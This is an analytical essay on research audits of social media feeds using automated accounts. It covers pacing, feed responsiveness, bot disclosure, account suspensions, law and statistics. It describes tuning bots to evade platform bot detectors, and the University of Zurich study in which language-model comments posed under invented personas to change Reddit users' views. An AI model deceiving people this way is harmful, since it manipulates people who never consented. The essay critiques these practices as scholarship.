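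Audits of TikTok more often base an account's activity on real use. Pecher and colleagues had each account spend one hour a day on the feed because that is the average time a TikTok user spends there. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertisements TikTok shows to minors, used one hour for the same reason. Both audits ran the hour as a single session, which the average does not justify, since a person may well open the app ten times for six minutes each.

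In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) paced their accounts to avoid TikTok's bot detection. The accounts watched ten videos, paused for an hour and started again, for up to 1,200 videos in six days. An account that reached that limit spent about 120 of the 144 hours pausing and the other 24 watching, so it can't have stopped for the night.

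| Researchers | Daily pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 20–30 actions in bursts, none at night | Sample of active Twitter accounts |
| Duskin and colleagues | Two sessions, about 200 posts | Apparently convenience |
| Ye and colleagues | Four collections, 2,000–3,000 posts | Apparently convenience |
| Morosini and colleagues | Eight ten-minute sessions, about 25 posts | Apparently convenience |
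| Pecher and colleagues; *The DSA's Blind Spot* | One session of an hour | Average time on TikTok |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Ten videos, an hour's pause, and so on, up to 200 videos | Avoiding bot detection |

### Why the drifters acted in bursts

People tend to do several things on a social network within a few minutes and then nothing for hours. Researchers call such behaviour bursty. To imitate it, Chen and colleagues drew the gap between one action and the next, Δt, from a power law:

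P(Δt) ∝ Δt^(−0.9)

Short gaps between actions are the most likely, and the probability falls slowly as gaps get longer. A gap of 100 minutes is about one-eighth as likely as one of 10 minutes. Because the exponent is below 1, the formula works only with a maximum gap; otherwise the probabilities would add up without limit. Chen and colleagues set the maximum at seven hours, then rescaled the gaps so that a drifter averaged 20 to 30 actions a day.

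The paper doesn't state a shortest gap. If it is one minute, the formula gives a mean gap of about 84 minutes and a median of about 32. The table compares these gaps with those of a program that has the same mean gap but is equally likely to act at any moment.

| | Power law | Equal chance at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 32 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Gaps under 5 minutes | 21% | 6% |
| Gaps over 3 hours | 18% | 12% |

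Under the power law, fewer than one gap in five is longer than three hours, but these gaps take up about 60 percent of the total time. A shorter minimum gap would make the pattern even burstier. With a minimum of one second, the mean gap would be 60 minutes and the median 9 minutes.

A mean gap of 84 minutes between actions allows only about 12 actions in a 17-hour day. To reach 25, the program would have to roughly halve every gap, which would bring the mean to about 41 minutes, the median to about 16 minutes and the longest gap to just under three and a half hours.

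Acting in bursts may have slightly affected what the drifters did. Because the program had access to only the latest 15 posts, several actions within a few minutes drew on nearly the same ones. A friend posting during a burst could get a like, a retweet and a comment, while friends who posted during a long gap got nothing. Chen and colleagues did not run drifters that acted at steadier intervals for comparison.

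Chen and colleagues did not base the exponent of 0.9 on measurements of human behaviour, but adjusted it by hand until Botometer, their own observatory's bot detector, gave the drifters the lowest bot scores. Those scores are weak evidence that the drifters' rhythm resembled a person's, because Botometer often mistakes people for bots. It would have been better to measure the gaps between posts in the sample that had supplied the figure of 20 to 30 actions a day. Nobody could repeat the tuning now, because Botometer provides only past scores.

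### Which actions change a feed

An audit account's pace matters mainly if the feed responds to what the account does. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) measured this response on YouTube, X and Reddit in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*. They ran 80 new accounts on each platform between 25 May and 2 June 2024.

Every account first liked posts about breakfast, lunch and dinner recipes, because YouTube and X show an empty homepage to an account with no history. The control accounts did nothing more. Each of the others then performed one kind of action on three topics in turn: the Kansas City Chiefs (an American football team), elections, and fitness. For each topic, it searched for posts, accounts or communities and acted on the top five results in order, at 20-minute intervals. The software recorded the homepage every time. Accounts went through the topics in different orders and liked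 more recipes between topics to dilute the previous topic's effect.

The table shows how many percentage points each action added to the topic's share of the homepage, compared with the control accounts and averaged over the three topics. Asterisks mark figures that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Action | YouTube | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +0.4* | −0.8* | +0.4* |
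| Open a post or video | +17.5 | +0.6* | +4.2 |
| Like or upvote | +21.3 | +2.7* | +3.3 |
| Follow or subscribe | +4.3 | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Join a community | Not tested | +0.4* | +21.7 |

Most of the 21.3-point change that Habib and colleagues measured after their accounts liked YouTube videos came from watching the videos, although they describe YouTube as very sensitive to likes. The accounts had to open a video before they could like it, and the like itself added perhaps 4 points. An account therefore can't be passive on YouTube in the way it can on X, because every video it plays changes its homepage.

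On X, following was the only action that clearly changed the mix of topics. Likes moved posts on the liked topic further up the page without significantly increasing their number. This suggests that a few likes would not have changed the feeds much in Duskin and Ye's audit, where accounts never liked anything. The result is weaker support for passive audits of X's current system, which relies on recent actions. It may be limited even for 2024, because Habib and colleagues suggest that X may hold back personalisation for new accounts with few connections, or may take longer than 20 minutes to react.

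Politics was an exception on X. Liking or following political accounts had no significant effect on the share of political posts, and after repeated actions the estimated effect turned negative. Habib and colleagues interpret this as a sign that X played down politics. However, for the control accounts they measured the change in the share of cooking posts, whatever the treated accounts' topic, so a negative estimate could mean that cooking posts became more common in the controls' feeds. This flaw is probably small, since the estimated effect of searching was close to zero on all three platforms. It also can't explain why the effect was lower for politics than for football and fitness, which had the same kind of control.

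The result is harder to reconcile with the audits in which accounts that followed politicians got intensely political feeds. Those accounts had followed little else, and their feeds had weeks to adjust, whereas Habib's accounts had liked recipes and followed at most five accounts on each topic.

Repetition also mattered. On YouTube, each additional like or subscription raised the topic's prominence by roughly the same amount, while each additional view added less than the one before. On Reddit, opening and upvoting posts had a greater effect with repetition. An account that likes five videos a day will therefore get a different YouTube homepage from one that likes a single video, even if both follow the same rule about what to like. Habib and colleagues are unclear about how many actions produced the table's figures. In one place they attribute the figures to the first of the five actions,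 but elsewhere they say they used the homepages recorded at the end.

### Watching as an action on TikTok

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so a researcher can't determine an account's feed simply by choosing whom it follows. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, cite an earlier audit that nevertheless found following to be the strongest influence on the feed, ahead of likes and viewing time. Viewing time also affects the feed, and an account can't scroll through TikTok without producing some.

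Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how many videos an account has to watch before the feed responds. Each bot had an interest in gaming, food or both. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, to classify whether each video matched the bot's interest, based on its description and hashtags. If it did, the bot watched the video again, liked it and followed its creator.

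The researchers found that matching videos suddenly became more frequent after an average of 66 videos for gaming bots, 93 for bots with two interests and 140 for food bots. Over the whole run, 67 percent of the gaming bots' videos matched their interest, compared with 52 percent for the food bots. The more a feed filled up with a bot's interest, the fewer new hashtags the bot came across. Because the bots always rewatched, liked and followed together, the experiment can't show which of these actions TikTok responded to.

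These figures suggest that researchers should measure an account's age in videos watched rather than days. An account that watches 50 videos a day would reach the turning point for gaming on its second day and for food on its third. At ten videos a day, it would reach them after one week and two weeks. Two audits that both report "the feed after five days" could therefore describe a feed that has settled and one that has barely begun to respond. Within a single audit, gaming may also be at a later stage than food, which would look like a bias towards gaming.

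Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for unequal activity by comparing accounts in pairs, each with one Democratic and one Republican account from the same state and week. They counted the same number of recommended videos for both accounts in a pair, so if one had seen 700 and the other 900, they used only the first 700 of each. They left out pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150.

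Their study is the largest political audit of TikTok so far. From the end of April to early November 2024, they started 21 new accounts every week on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, a partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party. It then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. A few neutral accounts in Georgia skipped the first day. Of 567 attempts, 323 produced usable data. The others failed mainly because TikTok detected the bot or the internet connection dropped.

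*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported that accounts seeded with Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than accounts seeded with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, most of it attacks on Democrats. The skew was larger than predicted by any of the researchers' 48 models of feeds determined by engagement such as likes, comments and shares. In the researchers' survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that they saw positive content about their own side.

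The survey makes it less likely that the bots' odd schedule caused the skew, though people's impressions of their own feeds are not reliable measurements. The political labels are another weakness, because three language models voted on each video's politics from its English transcript, and only about 23 percent of the recommended videos had one. The team compared the videos that had transcripts with a large sample of those that didn't and found no significant difference in partisan balance.

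### Checking that the seed has taken effect

Researchers may count an account as Democratic once it has watched 400 Democratic videos, but TikTok may not. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the channels used to seed its accounts were matched by followers and likes, but that the Republican ones were more often independent creators and the Democratic ones more often officeholders. If TikTok learns less about a viewer's interests from 400 clips of officeholders than from 400 clips of influencers, the Democratic accounts would get less content from their own side and more from the other, which is the pattern the study found. Weak seeding could therefore account for part of the gap, though it doesn't easily explain why so much of the extra content attacked Democrats.

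Yan and Wu wanted to know whether TikTok orders the comments under a video differently for left-wing and right-wing viewers. In a pilot, their accounts just watched a large number of partisan election videos, which did not produce a clearly partisan feed. In the experiment itself, in April 2025, 20 accounts instead searched by name for partisan channels such as Fox News or MSNBC, and watched ten videos on each of five channels a day for three days.

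The researchers then requested recommendations from TikTok's servers without playing the videos, because playing them would have counted as watching and changed the account. They collected about 60 videos per account and labelled them by hand. An account passed if more than 35 percent of its videos were political and more of them matched its assigned side than the opposite one. The threshold comes from earlier research that found TikTok gives 30 to 50 percent of a feed to interests it already knows about. Accounts that failed got up to two more days of training.

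Seventeen accounts passed, nine on the left and eight on the right. On average, 45 percent of the left-wing accounts' videos leaned left and 5 percent leaned right. For the right-wing accounts, 41 percent leaned right and 6 percent left. These accounts and five untrained ones then opened the comments under 65 politically neutral election videos. All saw nearly the same comments, but on about a quarter of the videos the order differed noticeably between left-wing and right-wing accounts. If the team had used accounts that only watched videos, it might have found no difference in order and wrongly concluded that TikTok doesn't personalise comments.

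Yan and Wu credit the search, which they consider a clearer signal of interest than watching. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the pilot and the experiment also used different videos. One used a random sample and the other used videos from a few prominent channels. In tests by Habib and colleagues, searching alone had almost no effect on YouTube, X or Reddit. The accounts in the election study never searched during their six days of recommendations, and watching was enough to give them partisan feeds. They had watched up to 400 videos in a day through the phone app, while Yan and Wu's accounts used TikTok's website. Either the number of videos or the use of the app could matter.

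Dropping the accounts that failed was safe for Yan and Wu because they were studying comments. The same rule would distort the results of a study of the feed itself. If TikTok did push Republican content, the Democratic accounts whose feeds leaned Republican would fail the test, and dropping them would remove the evidence. Researchers studying the feed could still take a first sample of it without playing it, but they should keep every account in the analysis and report how many on each side passed. If fewer Democratic accounts passed after the same number of videos, repeating the seeding with other Democratic channels would help show whether the cause was TikTok or the choice of seeds.

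## Should an audit account show that it is automated?

An audit account's feed depends on what the account follows and does, while other users see its name, picture and short description and guess from these whether a person runs it. If the profile makes clear that a program runs the account, it deceives nobody, but users may ignore or block the account and the platform may restrict it. If the profile looks like a person's, the account is likely to be treated like a person's, but it misleads the users who come across it.

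### Robots, blank profiles and landscapes

Chen and colleagues chose to signal that their drifters were automated. They named them after robots in art and literature, used robot pictures from the public domain and filled the profile descriptions with random quotations, leaving out anything political. The drifters sent no direct messages. The researchers argued that anyone who started a conversation with a drifter would see at once that it was a bot. That is probably true, but someone who only received a like may not have realised it, because they saw just a robot's name and a small robot picture, and plenty of people use such pictures too.

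Indiana University's ethics board approved the experiment and waived informed consent. A few years earlier, it had approved the opposite design. For *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, students built 39 Twitter bots meant to pass for people at a glance. They gave each bot interests, a taste in music and a favourite sports team, and wrote its first posts by hand. The team wanted real users in one area to follow the bots and pick up new hashtags from them. Readers can therefore infer little from ethics approval about whether an account was open about being automated.

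Duskin and colleagues gave their accounts nondescript names and left the description, photo and banner empty to avoid "any amount of deception". The University of Washington decided that the study did not involve human subjects and needed no review by its board. An empty profile contains no false claims, but it doesn't disclose that the account is automated. A stranger might take the account for spam or for a newcomer who hasn't added a photo yet.

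Morosini and colleagues needed human-looking names because they were testing whether X treats men and women differently. GPT-4o proposed names to fit each persona, and an image generator made profile pictures of landscapes and other subjects without people, to avoid suggesting an age or race. Their ethics board granted an exception. The researchers note that the agents never posted anything, which kept their effect on other users small.

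The agents liked 14,095 posts, about 17 per account, which was too few to change anyone's standing on X. Each like added one to a post's public count. X had stopped showing people's likes to the public in June 2024, but it still told authors who had liked their posts, so some authors will have seen likes from a man or woman who didn't exist.

| Accounts | Profile | Contact with other users | Ethics review |
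|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* | Invented people | Follows and posts | Approved |
| Chen and colleagues | Fictional robots | Follows, likes, posts and replies | Approved, consent waived |
| Duskin and colleagues | Blank | Follows only | Judged not to involve human subjects |
| Morosini and colleagues | Human names, landscapes | Likes and a few follows | Exception granted |

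The most active of the three audits, Chen's, was also the most open. The other two did less to people and told them less.

### Users, the platform and readers

Besides deciding how open to be with other users, a researcher has to decide what to tell the platform and what to tell readers of the published paper.

Chen and colleagues were fairly open with Twitter about their drifters, which used its official interface under its terms for academic research. But they also adjusted the timing of the drifters' activity until a bot detector rated them as human as possible. The later audits on X used the website as an ordinary user would and did not disclose that they were automated. Morosini's team took several precautions to make its accounts resemble ordinary users.

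An audit account has a good reason to hide its automation from the platform, because the platform is what the audit tests. Résumé experiments don't tell employers which applications are fake, because employers would then answer those carefully. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was on a test stand and cut its emissions only there. Nobody has shown that a social network similarly changes its behaviour for audit accounts, but an auditor who disclosed them couldn't rule it out.

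This reason doesn't apply to other users, because the ranking system can still be tested if everyone who comes across the account knows it is automated. But the platform reads every profile, so labelling the account a research bot in its description also reveals this to X. An auditor who hides the automation from the company must therefore hide it from users too, and the way to deal with this is to interact with them as little as possible.

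An audit paper should report everything that could affect the result, including how the profiles looked and how many accounts the platform removed, but many do not. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok. One of the earlier teams had linked to code that no longer existed. The other had published incomplete code, and it was unclear how long the bots should watch a video.

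Complete openness towards readers also carries a risk, because code that helps an audit account avoid detection would help people who run fake accounts for a living. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the accounts followed, did and were shown, but to describe the precautions against detection only in outline.

### Results that depend on the profile

A profile matters most when an experiment measures what other people do. Chen and colleagues, for example, counted followers and concluded that partisan accounts gain more.

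The best evidence on this comes from field experiments that assigned profiles at random. In one, reported by Mosleh, Martel, Eckles and Rand in 2021, bots posing as Democrats or Republicans followed 842 Twitter users. Users were about three times as likely to follow back a bot that shared their party. The strength of the bot's professed loyalty made no difference, and Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side equally.

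*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports the opposite reaction, blocking. Human-looking bots again followed randomly chosen users. In the first of two experiments, people were 12 times as likely to block a bot of the other party as one of their own. In the second, they were four times as likely to block a bot of the other party as a neutral one.

A partisan profile clearly affects who follows an account, but there is no good evidence that it affects who replies to it. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* tested whether people would reply to someone who corrected a false story they had shared. In a survey version with about 800 people, an existing connection with the person making the correction raised the chance of a reply by about 8 percentage points. A shared party raised it by about 3 points, which could have been chance. In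 a second survey, with 948 people, the effect of a connection was about 10 points, and a field experiment had shown the same pattern.

Profile pictures have been studied less. *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential?* (2019) compared bots that used an ordinary portrait with bots that used an eye-catching photo of a young man or woman. The portrait bots had a higher median number of followers, but the others scored higher on Klout, a defunct commercial measure of online influence. Gender made no noticeable difference. These results are weak, and because both kinds of picture showed people, they don't show how a picture that identifies an account as automated would perform.

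None of these experiments compared an account identified as a bot with one that wasn't. The nearest test comes from outside social media. In 2019 Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but when the researchers told the partners they were playing against a bot, this advantage disappeared and didn't return as the game went on.

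Bots that don't hide that they are automated can still get a response. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on the design and ethics of bot experiments, describes Twitter bots that recruited volunteers without pretending to be human. Disguising a bot is also fairly easy. *Social Bots* (2017) describes 30 bots that gained followers by following people and waiting for them to follow back. The fake identities fooled many of these followers, though it probably helped that people wrote the bots' posts.

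For the drifters, the robot profile could have affected the feed as well as the follower count. The program limited how many accounts a drifter could follow, and each new follower raised that limit by one. By mid-November 2019 the average drifter had about 111 followers and followed about 223 accounts. If the robot profile deterred half of the people who would have followed a human-looking account, a drifter with a human face would have had about 222 followers and could have followed about 335 accounts.

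If everyone disliked robots equally, the order of the groups would stay the same, but the gaps between them would be too small. The Right drifters averaged 157 more followers than the Centre ones, and in that case the gap would have been 314 without the robot profile. If conservatives and liberals reacted differently to robots, part of the gap between Left and Right would come from the profile. Mosleh and colleagues found that both parties favoured their own side equally, which makes a large difference in their reactions to robots less likely, though the bots in that study posed as people. Running some of the drifters with blank profiles would have settled the question easily.

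### What a silent reader is shown

People have little reason to look at the profile of an account that never acts. X's published description of its ranking system mentions the accounts a user follows and the posts the user has reacted to, but not the profile picture. Unless X restricts it, a passive account with a robot's face should therefore get much the same feed as one with a human face.

The null result for men's and women's names in Morosini's experiment offers some support. For political posts, the estimated effect of a man's name on what ranking added was 0.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.45 to +3.25. That rules out a large effect but not a modest one. A robot's name also differs more from a person's name than a woman's name does from a man's.

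Other users can still affect a silent reader by blocking it, which ends the follow and removes the blocker's posts from its chronological feed. If people block followers from the other party much more often, an openly partisan account will lose opposing voices, and its feed will look more one-sided for reasons unrelated to ranking. Protected accounts could have the same effect, since their owners approve each follower and may turn down a robot.

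The risk depends on whom the account follows. The news outlets, politicians and party bodies that Ye and colleagues chose are unlikely to look at each new follower. Half of Duskin's accounts followed accounts that Twitter suggested, which tended to be big, but the other half followed people whom their friends had retweeted. Some of those people may have had small followings and might well look at a new follower. A blank profile was sensible there because it showed no party affiliation that people could object to.

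### Accounts that platforms restrict or remove

Hiding from the platform doesn't always work, and most audits lose accounts.

| Researchers | Accounts or runs | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 15 | 2 suspended, and not reactivated before the end |
| Duskin and colleagues | 20 | 2 left out because of gaps in their data |
| Morosini and colleagues | 1,120 planned | 294 never got through registration; the median survivor was active on 12 of 24 days |
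| Ibrahim and colleagues | 567 | 244 gave no usable data |
| Mosnar and colleagues | About 42 | 5 banned during the audit, 15 afterwards |

Losing accounts biases the result when the platform is more likely to remove some kinds of account than others and those accounts had unusual feeds. Random losses would only leave the researcher with less data and wider margins of error.

Suppose a team runs 30 right-leaning and 30 left-leaning accounts and measures what share of the links in their feeds lead to unreliable sites. The left-leaning accounts average 12 percent. Of the right-leaning accounts, 20 also see 12 percent, but ten are connected to people who post many unreliable links and see 30 percent. The right-leaning average is therefore 18 percent, a gap of 6 points. The platform then suspends those people and eight of the ten accounts connected to them. The remaining 22 right-leaning accounts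 average (2 × 30 + 20 × 12) / 22, or 13.6 percent, and the gap shrinks to 1.6 points. The team would report that right-leaning and left-leaning accounts see nearly the same share of unreliable links.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If the platform suspends accounts for following too many people too quickly, the remaining accounts will be those with short and perhaps more partisan friend lists. Twitter froze some of Duskin's accounts while they were adding friends, which is a milder form of this problem.

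Morosini and colleagues checked for uneven account losses more carefully than most. Among the 826 accounts that started, those with a changed location, age or gender lasted about as long as the unchanged ones, between 12.8 and 13.4 days on average. They dismiss the 294 registration failures, arguing that accounts with the same persona and profile condition are interchangeable, so a failure reduces precision but can't cause bias.

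That argument is mostly right, but it assumes that X's reasons for failing accounts are unrelated to how it later treats them. The accounts in a group had different names and internet addresses, and X may have let through the ones it found least suspicious. Failure rates also differed slightly between conditions. Of the 280 accounts planned for each condition, 219 of the unchanged ones got through, but only 191 of those with a changed location. A chi-squared test on the four groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could easily be chance, but the test does not rule out a real one. The test of how long accounts lasted compared profile conditions, while the most striking results, such as the extra toxic posts for left-leaning personas, compare political camps. It would not have caught X removing one camp's accounts sooner than the other's.

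TikTok has been stricter with audit accounts. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of bots that differed in one respect, such as how long they watched certain videos or which country they appeared to be in. TikTok banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team dropped the country. Most of the 15 accounts it banned after the audit had only watched videos, without liking or following anything. These later bans left no gaps in the data, but if TikTok already suspected the accounts during the audit, it may have shown them something other than the usual feed.

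The effect of a restriction on an audit account can be mistaken for a finding about the platform's recommendations. Accounts in different countries mostly got very different videos, but one German account's videos resembled those of the American control accounts. TikTok had flagged the account as suspicious, and it couldn't complete all four sessions. Mosnar and colleagues think the smaller number of videos may explain the resemblance. From the similarity scores alone, a reader might have concluded that TikTok recommends much the same videos to Germans and Americans. The researchers also found that some of their rented connections weren't in the country the provider had named, which may have led to some of the bans and would in any case make comparisons between countries less reliable.

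The team's best idea was to request its bots' records afterwards, using the European data protection law that lets users ask a company for the data it holds on them. The watch histories matched the bots' logs almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The website is a likelier cause than a hidden penalty for bots, because the team found the same gap in ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the phone app showed up as expected. Either way, TikTok's system may never have received those likes. This may partly explain why the study found that watching had more influence than liking or following, which contradicts earlier audits.

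### X's rules and the ruling in Sandvig v. Barr

X allows bots and offers a label that marks an account as automated and names the account of the person responsible. But its automation rules forbid running an account by scripting the website, and its terms forbid scraping without written consent. A compliant audit would have to use the official interface, which doesn't supply the ranked "For You" feed, so even a labelled account can't be used to study that feed without breaking the rules.

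The terms that took effect on 15 November 2024 also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million within 24 hours. Ye's accounts collected 9.79 million posts in seven weeks, or about 200,000 a day. That is well below the limit, but a team with ten times as many accounts would exceed it.

Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic, and in a footnote they cite a 2018 decision in Sandvig v. Barr that they say allowed researchers to break platforms' terms of service for research. This overstates the ruling and misdates it. The Sandvig v. Barr opinion dates from March 2020, and the 2018 decision in the same case only let part of the lawsuit go ahead.

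The plaintiffs wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and argued that prosecuting them would violate their freedom of speech. Judge John Bates, of the federal district court in Washington, concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the act. Since the researchers' plan was legal under that reading, he dismissed the case as moot without ruling on free speech.

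The ruling was about criminal law, so a company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Other courts also don't have to follow a district judge's decision. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly too in Van Buren v. United States in 2021, but left open whether limits that exist only in a contract or policy could count under it. Researchers are in a weaker legal position if a company has told them personally to stop. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a firm, Power Ventures, had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

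An American team that runs a few dozen silent accounts faces little risk of prosecution, but it may well lose the accounts and could in principle be sued.

### European and American law on access and disclosure

Under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must give qualified researchers publicly accessible data from their platforms, in real time where technically possible. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU.

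The European Commission has begun to enforce the Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. On 5 December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of the act, including terms that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for instance by scraping.

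Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to public data, which helps those who want to know what was posted. It is less clear that it helps an auditor, because the feed that X assembles for a logged-in account is visible only to that account, and Article 40(12) doesn't mention fictitious accounts. Under another part of the same article, researchers vetted by national regulators can request data that isn't public, and rules for this have applied since October 2025. Such requests might eventually yield records of what X recommended to real users, but X would be supplying the evidence for its own audit.

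Separate rules require bots to identify themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An account that only follows and reads also barely interacts with anyone, and a fixed table of probabilities such as the drifters' may not legally be an AI system. It is harder to say whether the requirement covers agents like Morosini's, which run on a general commercial model and like strangers' posts.

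California's law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person in the state while hiding that it is a bot, if the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or to influence their vote. An audit account that posts nothing wouldn't come under it. An account that shared political posts at random just before an election wouldn't be meant to sway anyone, but its makers might find that awkward to explain.

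### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The law therefore leaves most of the question to researchers and their ethics boards, and an experiment that came to light in April 2025 shows how badly they can handle it. To test how well language models can change people's minds, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The comments were posted over several months, under personas that included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history.

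The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators complained to the university. Its ethics commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

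The defence of the Reddit experiment was that people would have behaved differently if they had known they were arguing with a machine. That is true, and auditors make the same argument for hiding from X that their accounts are automated. But the Reddit experiment tested the people it deceived, and set out to change their opinions with invented life stories. An audit of a feed tests a company's ranking system, and ideally other users never notice the audit account.

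Morosini and colleagues suggest letting future agents write posts and replies, because this would give X more data and might lead it to personalise the feed more strongly. They add that such agents would need much closer ethical oversight. Researchers would also have to decide whether the profile should say that the account is automated, since a persona that replies to strangers under an invented name is taking part in their conversations.

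## Are the differences larger than chance, and do they last?

Chen and colleagues assigned each of their 15 drifters a news account to follow first. They assigned nothing by day or by post, so the unit of the experiment is the drifter. Similarly, the sample size of a drug trial is the number of patients, because taking one patient's blood pressure a hundred times gives a precise figure for that patient but little idea of how the next one will respond.

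Accounts with identical settings still end up with different feeds, so a difference between two accounts may be due to chance. Some of this comes from the accounts' own random choices. For example, of the three drifters that began with The Washington Post, one ended up with more than six times as many followers as another. But accounts that never act diverge too, because the platform treats them differently. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found two possible reasons in the code that X released in September 2025. Many settings get their values only when the system runs, and those values can differ between the groups of users X tests changes on. The code also contains an option, off by default, that multiplies the ranking weights by 1 + b, where b is a random number that depends on the user and the day. X replaced this code in January 2026 but probably still runs experiments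 on its users, and an auditor can't see which test group an account is in.

### Twin accounts

Researchers usually measure this noise by running a twin, a second account with the same settings that does the same things at the same time. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) describes the method for search engines. Its accounts sent each query simultaneously to the same server address, and one control account had an exact duplicate, so any difference between those two had to be noise. If twins share 70 percent of their results and a treated account shares 60 percent with the control, the treatment explains at most the extra 10 points of difference.

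*Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) used the same logic on Amazon, with 36 treated accounts, two controls and a twin for each control. This design needs few extra accounts, but it measures the noise only twice. When Mosnar and colleagues compared control accounts with the same setup on TikTok, the similarity between feeds averaged 11 percent but ranged from 2 to 28 percent, so a single pair could have given either extreme.

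Ordinary twin accounts start with no viewing history, so they measure the noise in a new user's feed. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to create twins that share a viewing history. They recorded the data that TikTok's phone app sent while one account watched cooking videos, rewrote it so that it seemed to come from four other accounts, and sent it to TikTok's servers. This gave the four accounts a viewing history without playing a video. The team then requested the next 200 videos for each account, again without playing them. The four accounts got about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than three accounts with no history. Kaplan and colleagues didn't expect the feeds to be identical, because TikTok's system has randomness built in.

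Cloning lets a researcher take one history and send it down several paths. Kaplan and colleagues had some clones skip the cooking videos and others mark them "Not interested". In a first test, with two accounts per treatment, cooking made up 16 percent of the feed for the skippers and 4.75 percent for the accounts that used the button. The researchers pooled the 400 videos in each group and ran a standard test for two proportions, which treats every video as an independent observation. Videos in one account's feed are not independent, and the usual adjustment divides their number by

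1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of videos per account and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between accounts. Suppose identical accounts typically differ by about 7 percentage points in their share of cooking videos, which would make ρ about 0.05. With m = 200, the divisor is about 11, and the 400 videos are worth about 37 independent ones. The gap between 16 and 4.75 percent is 5.2 standard errors wide by the original calculation and 1.6 by this one, too few to rule out chance.

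The 7-point figure is a guess, but the rest of the study shows that runs vary. The team ran the whole experiment five times for each of three topics. The button worked significantly better than skipping in three of five runs for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for sports betting. The results of these 15 runs are better evidence that the button works than the thousands of videos in them.

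### The drifters' followers

The drifter study's finding that partisan accounts gain followers faster has the same problem. Chen and colleagues recorded each drifter's followers daily and calculated the change from one record to the next. This gave 373 to 389 changes per group, or about 129 per drifter, and they compared the groups as if each change were a separate observation. In the supplement, they also fitted one growth rate to each drifter and compared the groups using three rates each.

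The table gives both versions. The t value is the gap between two groups divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the starting account made no difference.

| Comparison | Daily changes | One growth rate per drifter |
|---|---|---|
| Right against Centre | t = 8.00, p < 0.001 | t = 5.43, p = 0.006 |
| Left against Centre | t = 5.13, p < 0.001 | t = 2.71, p = 0.054 |
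| Right against Left | t = 3.84, p < 0.001 | t = 2.60, p = 0.060 |

Chen and colleagues call the results consistent and note that they are more significant where the test has more degrees of freedom, meaning more independent information about how much the data vary. But the extra degrees of freedom come from counting the same three accounts 129 times each. The daily test is a good way to check whether these three Right drifters grew faster than these three Left ones. Predicting whether a new drifter that started with Breitbart would outgrow a new one that started with The Nation requires knowing how much drifters with the same start differ from one another, and only the test with one rate per drifter measures that.

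Five groups also make ten possible pairs. If the starting accounts had no effect at all and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. Chen and colleagues write that their main results pass. The follower results pass in the daily version, but with one rate per drifter even the clearest, Right against Centre, narrowly fails with a p-value of 0.006. The correction is strict, and someone who had planned only the three comparisons in the table could fairly use 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. Right against Centre would pass at that threshold, and the other two would still fail.

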